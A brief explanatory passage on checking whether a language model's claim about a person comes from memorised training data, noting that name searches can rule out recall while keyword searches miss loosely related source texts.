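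Searching the training data for the person's name is more useful, because a name that never occurs under any spelling rules out recall. But a search for matching words won't find the text behind a guess. For example, the guess "Jean Tavernol's native language is French" might come from a biography of another Jean who "grew up in Lyon and wrote all his novels in French", even though the two passages share almost no words.
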